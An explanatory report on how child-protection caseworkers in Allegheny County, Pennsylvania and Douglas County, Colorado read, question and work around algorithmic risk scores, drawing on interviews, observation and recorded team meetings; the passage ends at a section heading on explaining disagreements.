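# How frontline caseworkers describe working with algorithmic decision tools in the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands

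## What the tools ask of caseworkers, and how researchers study it

Algorithmic decision tools in public services are computer programs that use past records or questionnaire answers to estimate how likely an event is in a person's life. Child-protection agencies in the United States use them to estimate whether a child will end up in foster care. Danish job centres have used them to predict long-term unemployment, and the Dutch probation service has used them to predict reoffending. The output is a risk score, which is a number or category assigned to a person or case. When a tool sorts benefit claimants or debtors into groups in this way, researchers usually call it a profiling tool.

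In most of these agencies, the score is officially only advisory. A caseworker, a public employee who handles individual people's cases, sees the score and then decides whether to investigate a family, offer someone a training course or recommend closer supervision. The caseworker must therefore judge both the person and the score, usually with little time for either.

### Discretion at the front line

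Much of the research on these workers starts from Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which predates the tools. Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, including teachers, police officers, judges and social workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, which is the room that rules and managers leave a worker to decide a case by judgement. His central claim was that their daily decisions, added together, are the policy. For example, a legislature can write a housing programme, but applicants experience the programme as what the clerk does with their case.

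Lipsky thought discretion was hard to remove from frontline work. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and the public wants a human response to particular circumstances, even while it demands equal treatment. Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in his day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively.

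His account of public housing in Boston describes an agency that tried anyway. In December 1968 the housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule that staff would offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked sending people where they did not want to live, and they worried most about their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, files went missing, and project managers failed to report vacancies. The integration plan did not work. Workarounds like these are informal ways of keeping the work going while avoiding or changing the effect of a rule or a tool. The Boston staff had a humane-sounding reason for theirs, but the effect was to keep housing segregated.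 A caseworker's reason for getting round a score may also sound humane even if the effect is harmful.

*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky paid too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion of their own and influence how much frontline workers get. This matters for scoring tools because managers decide what a high score triggers and how hard it is for caseworkers to disagree with it.

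Computers changed casework in some offices long before anyone there predicted risk. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how this happened with Dutch student grants. Officials at the grants department once knew many of their students and had enormous leeway. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student objected.

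Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy. They call the last stage, where software handles routine cases without an official, a system-level bureaucracy. At that stage, discretion moves to the designers, who choose how to turn vague legal terms into code.

The grants officers of the early 1980s still had formal authority, the right on paper to make the decision, but they had mostly lost practical authority, the ability to decide differently without penalty. Caseworkers now describe a similar gap when they talk to researchers about scores. Child protection need not follow the same path as student grants, however. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they noted that laws with an if/then structure are much easier to program than laws that list interests to weigh. Unlike a grant formula,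 a forecast about a family does not supply a right answer, so somebody still has to decide what to do about it. The literature review *Digital Discretion* suggests that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in such work while weakening professional and relational ones, and that the outcome depends partly on how professionalised the workers are.

### From records to a number

An invented county will show how a score comes about. The county has records on 100,000 children from past referrals, a referral being a report of suspected maltreatment that the agency must either screen in (investigate) or screen out (close). For each child the records show what the agency knew on the day of the report, and whether it placed the child outside the home within the next two years. That placement is the predicted outcome. An analyst fits a formula that links the two:

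$$z = -4.0 + 0.5r + 1.0s + 0.4a, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the number of earlier referrals in the household, *s* is 1 if a sibling has ever been in foster care, *a* is 1 if the child is under three, and *p* is the estimated probability of placement. For a call about a two-year-old with three earlier referrals and a brother who was once in foster care, *z* is −1.1 and *p* is about 25 percent. For a ten-year-old with no record, *p* is about 2 percent.

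Caseworkers rarely work with *p* itself. The county ranks its 100,000 past children by probability and divides the list into twenty groups of 5,000. If an estimate of 25 percent falls in the nineteenth group, the screen shows a 19, meaning the estimate is higher than those for at least 90 percent of past children. If the formula is right, about 75 of every 100 children with this estimate will stay at home, although it is easy to read 19 out of 20 as near-certainty.

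Managers then decide which scores count as "high risk". If they flag scores of 18 and above, they flag about 150 of every 1,000 referrals; if they start at 16, they flag about 250. They can't choose between these thresholds from the records alone, because the choice depends on how many investigators the county can pay and how many missed cases it is willing to risk.

If the ten-year-old's teacher phoned this morning about a burn on the girl's arm, her estimate would still be 2 percent, because the call is not an input to the formula.

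Real tools work in much the same way but use more variables. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one from a large Colorado county. Its developers fitted a logistic regression, the type of formula used above, to about 500,000 past child-referrals, with several hundred candidate variables. The model scores 0.76 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that if the agency later removed one child and not another, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This tool doesn't use the current allegation either, because the text of incoming referrals never reaches the state servers that compute the score.

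The Colorado screen also displays the probability behind each score, which rises much faster at the top of the scale. It is under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. Grimon and Mills report that workers knew this but appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score in their meetings.

A score can also be accurate but predict something other than what the worker has to decide. The Colorado model predicts removal within two years, while the team has to decide whether to send an investigator now. Grimon and Mills explain that under state law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and therefore probably a low score. They should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it. A caseworker who departs from the score in either situation is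 not misjudging the risk.

### Four ways to put a score into the work

In the least demanding arrangement, caseworkers see a score beside the case. In the Colorado county just described, a team of about five people reads out the report, one of them (typically the supervisor) looks up the score, and the team discusses the case until it agrees. Workers who think the score is wrong can decide otherwise. Managers encouraged workers to consult the tool but did not require it, and nobody faced professional repercussions for not using it. The teams' notes still record a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

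Now suppose that in the invented county a score of 18 or more automatically marks the referral for investigation, and a worker who wants to close it must enter an override, a recorded decision not to follow what the tool or its protocol recommends. Agreeing with the tool then takes no effort, but disagreeing takes time, may require a supervisor's signature, and leaves the worker's name on the file if the child later comes to harm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a similar arrangement. Its tool condenses hundreds of data elements into one score for hotline staff, and according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county wrote guidelines that strongly encourage investigation of the highest-scoring cases.

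In other offices, including American foster-care agencies, the tool gives a score only after a worker fills in a form, so the worker can influence the score itself. Suppose the sibling item in the invented formula were replaced with a question for the caseworker, "Does the parent deny that there is a problem?", with the same weight of 1.0. Answering "no" rather than "yes" would lower the result for the two-year-old from 25 percent to 11. A worker who knows roughly which answers raise the number can choose the one that produces the result they already think is right. The records would show no override, and an auditor would see a worker who agreed completely with the tool.

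A dashboard displays a worker's whole caseload on one screen, with details such as the date of the last contact or the fields that are still empty. It need not predict anything about a client, and managers can use the same data to monitor the worker. The benefits department in Rotterdam introduced one for its work coaches. Dashboards put less pressure on any single decision than on how caseworkers spend the day, since an hour of good conversation may add no more to the data than a two-minute phone call.

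Offices mix these arrangements. Using a score can be voluntary under office policy but feel compulsory to a caseworker whose supervisor keeps asking about it. This is one reason for researchers to ask caseworkers about the tools as well as read the manual.

### How researchers find out

Agencies store scores and decisions but seldom record what happened in between, and for a long time few researchers studied it. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had engaged with child-welfare workers to learn their concerns and needs.

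Interviews are the best way to learn what caseworkers believe a score means, or what they are afraid of. But interviews depend on memory, and on what workers are willing to tell a stranger whom their boss has let in. If Lipsky is right that street-level workers hold on to their discretion and take pride in it, then a caseworker who says "I never just follow the score" is partly describing their work and partly claiming professional standing, and the interviewer can't easily separate the two.

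For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers partly addressed this by observing meetings first and then asking participants about specific moments from them, such as someone's frustration at the misuse of a tool. It is harder to answer a question about a specific incident with a platitude. The study comprised 20 interviews, with program directors, data specialists and therapists as well as caseworkers. That is enough to establish that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

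In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people work and asks them about it on the spot, which picks up things that workers find too ordinary to mention. *Sibyl* (2021), a project on making model predictions usable, included a visit to observe screeners in a Colorado county. It reports that screening a referral took five to ten minutes, with about one to two minutes of discussion before the decision. Any explanation of a score has to fit into that time. The screeners were working without the model during the visit, so the observations showed the pace of the job but not how people read a score. Short visits also have a more general weakness, because most people follow procedure more carefully when a visitor is watching.

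Long ethnography, in which a researcher keeps returning for months, partly reduces the effect of being observed. Workers get used to the visitor and go back to their habits, including habits that break the manual's rules. But the method lacks breadth, because one observer gets to know one office very well, and the findings depend heavily on how that observer interprets what happened there.

Recordings don't rely on an observer's memory. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to follow what teams said before and after they saw the score. The workers knew they were being filmed, and one remarks on tape, "Yes, this is why they're watching us." Eiermann and colleagues consider selective self-censorship unlikely, because the workers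 did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their personal interests. That is reasonable, but people who talk freely about their personal interests may still be careful about criticising a supervisor. Transcripts also capture only speech, so they would not show that a worker had seen a score of 19 and silently dropped an objection.

In design workshops, participants react to existing tools or sketch better ones. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) describes workshops that Brown and colleagues held with people involved in child welfare, who were uncomfortable with algorithmic systems that centred decisions on families' deficits. Workshops are good at drawing out objections of principle and wishes that no existing product meets, but they are weak evidence of how people behave at work, because participants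 are not under the pressure of a caseload.

Nearly all of this research needs the agency's consent, which comes with conditions. Douglas County agreed to film its own meetings, but under the data agreement Eiermann and colleagues cannot share the transcripts and must destroy the data when the agreement ends, so other scholars cannot recheck the original conversations. The published record also probably leans towards agencies that were comfortable being watched, since an office in the middle of a scandal over its tool is less likely to let researchers in. Neither limitation implies that the findings are wrong.

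### Four questions for every workplace

The same four questions apply to a hotline in Pennsylvania and a benefits office in Rotterdam. The first is how workers read the score, including whether they know which outcome it predicts and whether a 12 means anything to them. The second is how they work around the score, and whether the workaround shows up in the records. The third is who they fear will blame them, which could be a supervisor, an auditor, the client or a newspaper after a child's death. That fear can push a worker to follow the score or depart from it. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The fourth question is who makes the decision, both officially and in practice.

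No single method is good for studying all four. Caseworkers express fear in interviews, but it hardly ever shows in a transcript. Deference tends to be easier to see in a transcript than in an interview, because a worker who has slowly come to rely on a number may not realize it.

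## Child-abuse hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at its child-abuse hotline since August 2016, and other agencies have looked to its tool as a model. The score covers only some hotline reports. Under Pennsylvania law, allegations of abuse or severe neglect go straight to investigation. These made up 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a package of documents about the tool. The county can choose whether to investigate the remaining reports, which range from poor hygiene to inadequate housing. Its staff screened out 52 percent of them between 2010 and 2016.

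For these discretionary reports, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The call screener takes the report, searches the records, runs the tool and recommends whether to screen the referral in. A supervisor then decides. A referral that scores 18 or above is a mandatory screen-in, and a supervisor can close it only by entering an override and explaining it in writing.

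The county changed the screeners' job when it introduced the tool in August 2016. Before then, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, screeners collected information and often gave their opinion, but the supervisor made the decision. Preparing a referral took them 25 to 35 minutes on average. Some searched the county's data warehouse for nearly every report and others for fewer than half, so one screener might consider a father's recent arrest and another might miss it. Under the new process, screeners also rated each case for risk and safety, ran the score and made a formal recommendation, which the score could influence.

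In spring 2017 the evaluators surveyed the unit again, and 18 screeners replied. All of them said they were adequately prepared to use the tool, but only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately, and 13 (72 percent) thought that a score occasionally seemed wrong. Those with doubts worried that the tool could not take into account a family's particular circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

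Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that the tool was still a source of tension after about five years of use. Over two visits, they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They asked workers to think aloud on the job, and the interviews averaged 47 minutes. They watched screeners take 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. In total, they saw workers use the score about 21 times, which is too few to measure how often anything happens. The study is much stronger on how workers explained the score, sometimes with a live case in front of them.

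### What screeners learn from the call

Screeners learn things on the phone that aren't in the county's databases. They consider who is calling, how that person knows the child and what might have prompted the report. They use this and the records to build an explanation of what is going on in the family, and they judge the score against that explanation.

One screener described a case in which the score seemed to be high mainly because the report included the child's father, who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. With no other sign of immediate danger, the workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a visiting relative. The tool had no information about the visit, and the workers screened the referral in. The researchers also watched a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent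 had a clean past ten years and seemed to have started a new life.

Screeners have a more common reason to discount a score when parents report each other. During a custody fight, each parent may call the hotline repeatedly. Every call adds a referral to the family's history, and past referrals raise the score, so the parents can push their children's case towards a mandatory screen-in even if nothing has happened to the children. One screener said that after enough of these calls, the tool would recommend investigation regardless of what the latest report was about. Screeners call these "retaliation reports". They reason similarly about repeat calls from someone they suspect has misunderstood another culture.

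The screeners have useful knowledge about why the number is high, but they could easily get it wrong. A parent in a custody dispute may be reporting real neglect, and a screener who has heard several such disputes in a week may stop listening for it. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so they can describe the screeners' reasoning but can't say how often it was right. Statistical studies of the county's decisions, covered in a later section, are better suited to testing it.

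Workers had long wanted the tool to take the new allegation into account, and in 2018 the county added broad categories to the model, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" and "No/Inadequate Home", which the screener picks from. This helps a little, but "Parent/Child Conflict" can describe a shouting match or something much worse. One supervisor also complained that teenagers of 15 or 16 reported only for missing school could still score high if they had a long history with county programmes, although the supervisor did not think truancy put a child of that age at high risk.

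### Guessing the score

Few of the workers knew how the tool calculated its scores. They remembered some training, years earlier, in how to run it and view the result, but hardly any could recall learning which factors it used or how much each one counted. One screener asked the visiting researcher about this. The screen displayed only a number or a message that screening in or out was mandatory. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the 2017 survey, because a person can feel well prepared to operate a program without knowing how it works.

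The workers taught themselves how the tool scored families by guessing. While researching a family, a screener would say what score they expected, and colleagues would informally "gamble on what this score's gonna be", as one worker said. This was a reasonable way to learn, because guessing before they saw the score showed them when their theory was wrong. The office was open and crowded, so the group discussed surprising scores. A supervisor described talking with colleagues about a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it, even though the official procedure assigns each case to one screener and one supervisor.

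The guesses were often accurate. Kawakami and colleagues point out that Virginia Eubanks (2018), who spent a year reporting on the tool for her book *Automating Inequality*, had also found this in its early days.

Some workers also experimented by running the tool with one family member left out, then again with that person included. The difference between the two scores showed how much that relative added to the score. Workers could only do this to a limited extent, because the tool reads from saved records and changing many entries would make the file inaccurate. The comparison is also hard to interpret. Removing a father, for example, both reduces the number of parents on the report and removes his history, so the worker can't tell which change affected the score.

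Sometimes the scores made no sense to staff. One supervisor ran a case several times and saw the score move from 14 to 7, although the inputs appeared to be the same. The county has since confirmed to the Associated Press that a technical fault sometimes produced wrong scores for more than two years (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022), but nobody has linked the fault to this incident. A screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The same screener then reran a case that had an old truancy allegation, with new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse, and the score went up. This screener compared using the tool without knowing what went into it to having religious faith.

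Kawakami and colleagues checked the workers' theories against the developers' documentation of the model:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many past referrals raise the score | Past referrals raise it |
| More contact with public services and the courts raises it | Substance-abuse records raise it slightly and a victim's juvenile probation raises it, but records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly; the model has not used welfare records since November 2018 |
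| More people on the report raise it | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
| Younger victims get higher scores | Infants, toddlers and preschoolers count for more than teenagers |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Broad categories of current and past allegations have counted since 2018 |

The workers were right about whether most factors raised or lowered the score. Nobody established whether they were also right about how much each factor changed it, which matters just as much when someone decides that a single factor explains a score of 19.

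The belief that more people on a report means a higher score can predict scores well and still mislead. A weight in the model describes how the score changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed, but adding a person to a report also adds that person's history. One screener recalled a mother with no record at the agency. Adding the father turned the report into an automatic screen-in, which the screener attributed to his children with other people, who had long histories there. The belief would have predicted that jump. But a worker who concluded that the tool penalises large families, and overrode high scores for that reason, would be correcting for something the model does not do, because more children lower the score when the other inputs stay fixed.

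Some workers also noticed that poor families and families of colour tended to score higher, but they could not tell whether the model used race and income directly or used factors related to them. The county had considered race as a variable and left it out. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that because the data come from public systems, people with more involvement in those systems get higher scores than, for example, white middle-class families. Most of his staff seem to have had a less complete explanation.

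The county deliberately kept details of how the model works from its screeners. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who understood the model would manipulate their entries to get the score they wanted. That is a serious concern with tools that score a worker's own answers, but in Allegheny most of the inputs come straight from databases, and the allegation category is one of the few that a screener can choose. One worker did describe something close to what the designers feared, trying not "to go super crazy on allegations" if the entry seemed likely to raise the score unfairly.

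But that worker had picked up the idea without any official explanation of the model, so secrecy had not prevented it. The county also publishes extensive documentation of the tool online, so a determined screener could have looked up how it worked. Several workers said they could better judge when to trust the score if they knew how the tool produced it. The policy seems to have reduced staff trust in the county while providing little protection.

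### Safety today and placement in two years

Some workers objected to what the score predicts, so a better explanation of it would not have won them over. They saw their job as finding out whether a child is safe now, but the score covers the next two years. The tool's designers chose that period to make up for the workers' focus on the present.

Managers have tended to see the screeners' resistance as a problem of trust. A deputy director told the journalist Dan Hurley, for *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (2018), that screeners preferred to concentrate on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust a score on a screen was "a process". Kawakami and colleagues quote the interview and think it describes only part of the disagreement. Some of the workers they met rejected screening on long-term risk altogether. Others were willing to consider it, but nobody had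 explained how much a forecast for the next two years should affect a decision about whether to send an investigator to a house soon.

One screener objected that a child enters foster care because the agency asks for it, so any involvement by the agency increases the chance of the outcome that the tool predicts. The county's older records are consistent with this. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 13 percent of children in screened-in referrals entered care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those in screened-out referrals. But staff presumably screened in the more dangerous cases to begin with, so the comparison can't show whether the agency's involvement caused the difference. The same screener had heard managers promote the tool as a way to find families the agency would otherwise miss, but thought that it mostly flagged families the agency already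 knew well.

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners still found the score helpful when they were unsure, and one of those screeners relied on it more when in a hurry. A supervisor gave physical discipline as an example of a report that isn't straightforward. A screener said that when a report concerns a dirty house, it is hard to separate danger to the child from one's own standards of housekeeping, and the score could act as a check on personal bias. Another screener thought the unit's decisions had become a little more consistent.

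The score tended to help only when it was high or low. Workers said they struggled with scores between about 10 and 14 and generally disregarded them. According to one screener, supervisors complained that these "yellow reports" were driving them crazy. A middling score doesn't help a screener decide on a borderline call, and the tool gave no reasons that might have helped.

Most of the workers described the score as a minor influence, and some said it never changed their recommendation. However, the researchers saw one screener, who could recall no instance of such a change, prepare to screen out a referral, run the tool, see a high score and switch to screening in. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the threshold at which the rules required this. This is only one incident, but it is a reason for some caution about the other workers' denials.

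### Overrides and the people who count them

Pressure from managers is one explanation for why a screener would feel bound by a non-binding score. Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often they overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but they had the impression that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. Kawakami and colleagues left participants' code numbers off a few sensitive quotations so that nobody in the office would recognise the speakers, and several of those quotations are about this pressure.

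One supervisor said that when the high-risk rule applies to a score but the allegation is minor, the screener asks, "Do I have to?" The supervisor talks it through with them, aware that the analytics team is checking, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors said that they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgement. The workers in this study talked mostly about blame from inside the agency, though outsiders might expect their main fear to be a child's death after a closed case.

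Kawakami and colleagues interviewed only screeners and supervisors, so the workers' account of the meetings has not been checked against anyone else's. An agency that never reviewed its overrides would be negligent, and the analysts may have been trying to find out where the score was failing. If that was the purpose, the workers whose decisions were under review did not know it.

The override form added to the pressure. The designers wanted the written explanation to make workers slow down and reflect, and to collect reports of scores that looked wrong. Workers found the writing tedious and doubted that anyone used it. One supervisor usually received no acknowledgement. When replies did come, workers often found them dismissive, and some described them as hostile. One worker complained that "we are told why we're wrong", as if a screener could not have noticed something the algorithm had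 missed. Some people stopped sending feedback. The county did sometimes act on what workers wanted, as when it added allegation categories in 2018, but this does not seem to have changed their impression.

Workers also said they discussed the tool's faults with each other less than they used to and had become less likely to disagree with it. They attributed this partly to habit and partly to having lost hope of improving anything. In the county's data, this resignation would look the same as growing confidence in the score, because both produce fewer overrides.

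There was also pressure to screen referrals out. Once a supervisor screens a referral in, it goes to an investigating caseworker, who never sees the score. Investigators had complained to one supervisor about being sent out on cases that the supervisor had screened in only because of the high-risk rule. The supervisor called this "tricky", because the real reason was a score they could not see. The researchers watched the same supervisor close a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if the unit simply followed the tool.

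The county has a good reason for hiding the score from investigators. If they can't see it, it can't affect their findings about maltreatment or a decision to remove a child, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in an April 2024 research summary. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might well see more danger in an untidy kitchen. But the supervisor then has to defend a decision without mentioning what caused it. The secrecy can also frustrate people who work on the case later. Nico'Lee Biddle, a therapist and former contractor for the agency, told the Associated Press that she could see the report and the screening decision but never the tool, and that officials brushed her off when she asked why families had been referred.

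### The argument over who decides

The county has always said that its staff make the decisions. The algorithm's developers wrote in 2017 that they never intended it to replace human judgement. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, has described it as support for people who would otherwise make some 14,000 to 16,000 decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

Eubanks disputed this account in February 2018, after the county objected to an excerpt from her book. She had written that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation, which the county called false. She replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. Both sides agreed that a supervisor could intervene, so the dispute was partly about the word "automatic". The word matters to workers because only disagreeing with a high score takes effort. The county's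 own 2024 summary describes an arrangement close to the one Eubanks described, in which the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default at the high end of the scale and the supervisor may change it.

Eubanks also cited the county's statement that staff screened out 30 percent of the cases in the highest risk group, which she considered an unacceptable error rate. That inference is weak, because a supervisor's decision to close a case does not prove that the score was wrong. The figure is also fairly good evidence for the county's claim that people could and did overrule the tool.

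She had stronger grounds for two other concerns. The county had published the list of variables but refused her request for their weights, so an outsider could not tell whether a given record raised or lowered a family's score. She was also troubled that, according to Hurley's article, screeners and supervisors would get less discretion to override scores. The workers whom Kawakami and colleagues met a few years later still had the authority to override any score, but the meetings, forms and discouraging replies had made some of them reluctant to use it.

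### Rules and promises since the fieldwork

Under the rules in the county's 2024 summary, a score of 18 to 20 puts a referral under a "high-risk protocol" if at least one child in the household is younger than 16. A score of 1 to 12 puts it under a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven. In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the number, and the software fills in the corresponding decision. The county says supervisors override these defaults "regularly".

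The age limits remove some of the cases that workers complained about, such as a 16-year-old truant with no younger siblings. But under the rules, screeners see a number mainly for scores in the middle of the scale, including those that workers had found hardest to use. The rules also make the guessing game harder to play, since a screener who predicts a 19 will learn only that the score was 18 or more.

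In the same document, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services responds to Kawakami and colleagues. It accepts that screeners, despite training from the county, understood little about how the tool calculates its scores, and that this undermined their trust. It calls the theories workers came up with "uninformed" and not always accurate. It presents the controversy as a gap between perception and reality, and cites statistical studies to argue that the tool has improved screening decisions.

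Evidence that decisions improved on average answers some of the workers' complaints better than others. If a screener mistakenly believes that a large number of children raises the score, the county can correct this with a training session. But that evidence does not help a supervisor decide whether to screen in a harmless-looking report because someone is counting overrides. It is also a little unfair to call the workers' theories uninformed without mentioning that the county chose to withhold information from them.

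The county promised a training module on the science behind the tool, further evaluations of the tool's effects, and a clearer presentation of risk, possibly with separate scores for different outcomes. It also planned to give screeners individual feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken performance. This feedback could be valuable because screeners rarely learn what happened after a decision. It could also become another explanation of why the score was right, depending on what the county counts as good performance. Kawakami and colleagues had recommended that agencies develop measures of performance together with workers, but the county's plans don't include this. Noel had told the Associated Press in 2022 that his team didn't have much input into the tool's development.

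The tool was still in use in September 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 summary more precisely defines the predicted outcome as a safety problem so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home. Screeners who objected to the tool because it predicts what the agency and the courts will do would not accept the two descriptions as equivalent.

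## Recorded team meetings on child-protection reports in Douglas County, Colorado

Douglas County, a wealthy and fast-growing suburb of Denver, introduced a risk score for child-protection referrals in February 2019. It commissioned the tool from the Auckland research group that had developed Allegheny County's. As in Allegheny, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts a child's removal from home within two years. But a high score in Douglas County did not trigger a default decision, and small teams, rather than a screener and a supervisor, discussed most referrals.

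The county also filmed 52 meetings of some of these teams, but only 41 recordings saved properly. Eiermann and colleagues analysed the transcripts, which cover 207 referrals. Most of the evidence about Allegheny's screeners is their own descriptions of how they use the score, whereas these recordings show what workers said to each other as they looked at it. Only some of the teams could see a score, because the county was running a randomized trial of the tool. The developers' project page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, describes a year-long trial that began in February 2019, so the conversations are probably six or seven years older than the article.

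The county had reason to want a second opinion on its screening decisions. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues ran the model on referrals from 2016 and early 2017 for *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019). Staff had screened in 46 percent of the children who would have scored 1, the lowest risk score, and screened out more than 40 percent of those who would have scored 20, the highest. The developers called both shares excessive. That judgment assumes staff should have sorted children by their risk of removal rather than by the seriousness of the new report.

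### The order of a meeting

Colorado requires counties to use "RED teams", short for read, evaluate and direct. In Douglas County, each team had at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and its membership changed daily. Two or three teams met each morning to review the previous day's referrals. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, with a range of one to 40 minutes.

A team first spent about three minutes on the family's history, looking up the children's earlier contact with child protection and the parents' court records. It then spent four and a half minutes on the new report, which often lacked key details because the caller did not know or did not mention them. The caller might be a parent in the middle of a divorce, and the team had to consider whether to believe the report. The team then deliberated for just under three minutes and made a preliminary decision.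 A team with access to the tool looked up the score only after this, and considered whether to change its decision. The supervisor approved the result, and a second supervisor had to review any decision to screen out a child under six.

The county tried both orders over four weeks, first showing teams the score before the discussion and then after it, and chose the second. Showing the score first could have saved time and reduced confirmation bias, but there was concern that teams would screen in a referral with a high score without further thought. Showing it afterwards protected the workers' own judgement. It also meant that they saw the score after arguing for a position in front of their colleagues, when people tend to be least willing to change their minds. Recorded conversations might well be quite different in a county that showed the score first.

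All the caseworkers had attended a three-hour training session, where they were told that the score summarised a family's history, contained nothing about the current allegation and did not determine how they should respond. One person in the room could usually explain what the scores meant. Others admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used. Some referrals had no score because the software ran once a day and missed those that arrived after 5 pm.

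### What a score of 20 meant

At the time of the recordings, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of being placed outside the home within two years. At 20, the top score, the chance was 35 percent, so most children with that score would not enter care in that period.

A team that sees a 20 and thinks "this child won't be removed" is therefore probably right, even if it knows nothing else about the family. It will also seldom hear of cases that prove it wrong, and may come to believe that the scores overstate the risk. But a 35 percent chance of removal is at least seven times the chance for a child with a score below 9. The team also only has to decide whether somebody should look into the family's situation, which may be worth doing even if removal is unlikely. If it closes 20 referrals with the top score, it should expect about seven placements unless it can tell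 which families are safer than their scores suggest.

The developers' review of old referrals gives a rough idea of whether earlier teams could do that. Of the children who would have scored 20 but whose referrals staff had screened out, 27 percent were referred again and entered care within two years. That is not far below 35 percent. The two figures may describe different sets of children, and an investigation can itself lead to a placement, so the comparison does not prove that staff were poor at spotting the safer families. But it gives a team some reason to hesitate before closing a referral with a score of 20.

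Two features of the tool make teams' disagreement with its scores harder to interpret. A referral's score was the highest score of any child listed on it, including siblings who were not alleged victims, so a team could disagree with a score of 20 because it was thinking about a different child. The developers also trained the model to predict removal if the agency screened the referral in, so the score did not estimate what would happen to a child if the agency screened the referral out.

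The developers set the cut-offs for the 20 groups using data from greater Denver, where families tend to have higher risk than in Douglas County. Low scores were therefore more common in Douglas County than in greater Denver as a whole.

### Agreement and middling scores

When the score matched the preliminary decision, the team said so and moved on. Workers remarked that a low score "makes sense" or "is nice" when the team had decided to screen out a report. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's view.

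This treatment of the tool was one-sided. The model did not use the new allegation, which is as good a reason to doubt a score of 2 that supports closing a case as a score of 19 that weighs against closing it.

Teams found scores near the middle of the scale unhelpful, as Allegheny's screeners did. After one especially complex referral, a team that was unsure whether the evidence justified an investigation looked up the score and found an 8. "It's like, eh?" said one worker, who thought the score matched how the team felt. Another called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third called such scores "useless". The workers had to either investigate or close the case, and a middle score did not seem to favour either choice.

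Although an 8 was near the middle of the scale, it meant a less than 5 percent chance of placement, and the screen showed the percentages alongside the score. In the transcripts, workers discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored the percentages, or that the differences in the middle of the scale were too small to matter. The second explanation is reasonable for a choice between a 10 and a 12. But a team that had read the percentage for an 8 might have taken it as mild support for closing the case. The team could still reasonably have given it little weight, because the uncertainty often came from the new report, which the model had no information about.

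### Explaining a disagreement

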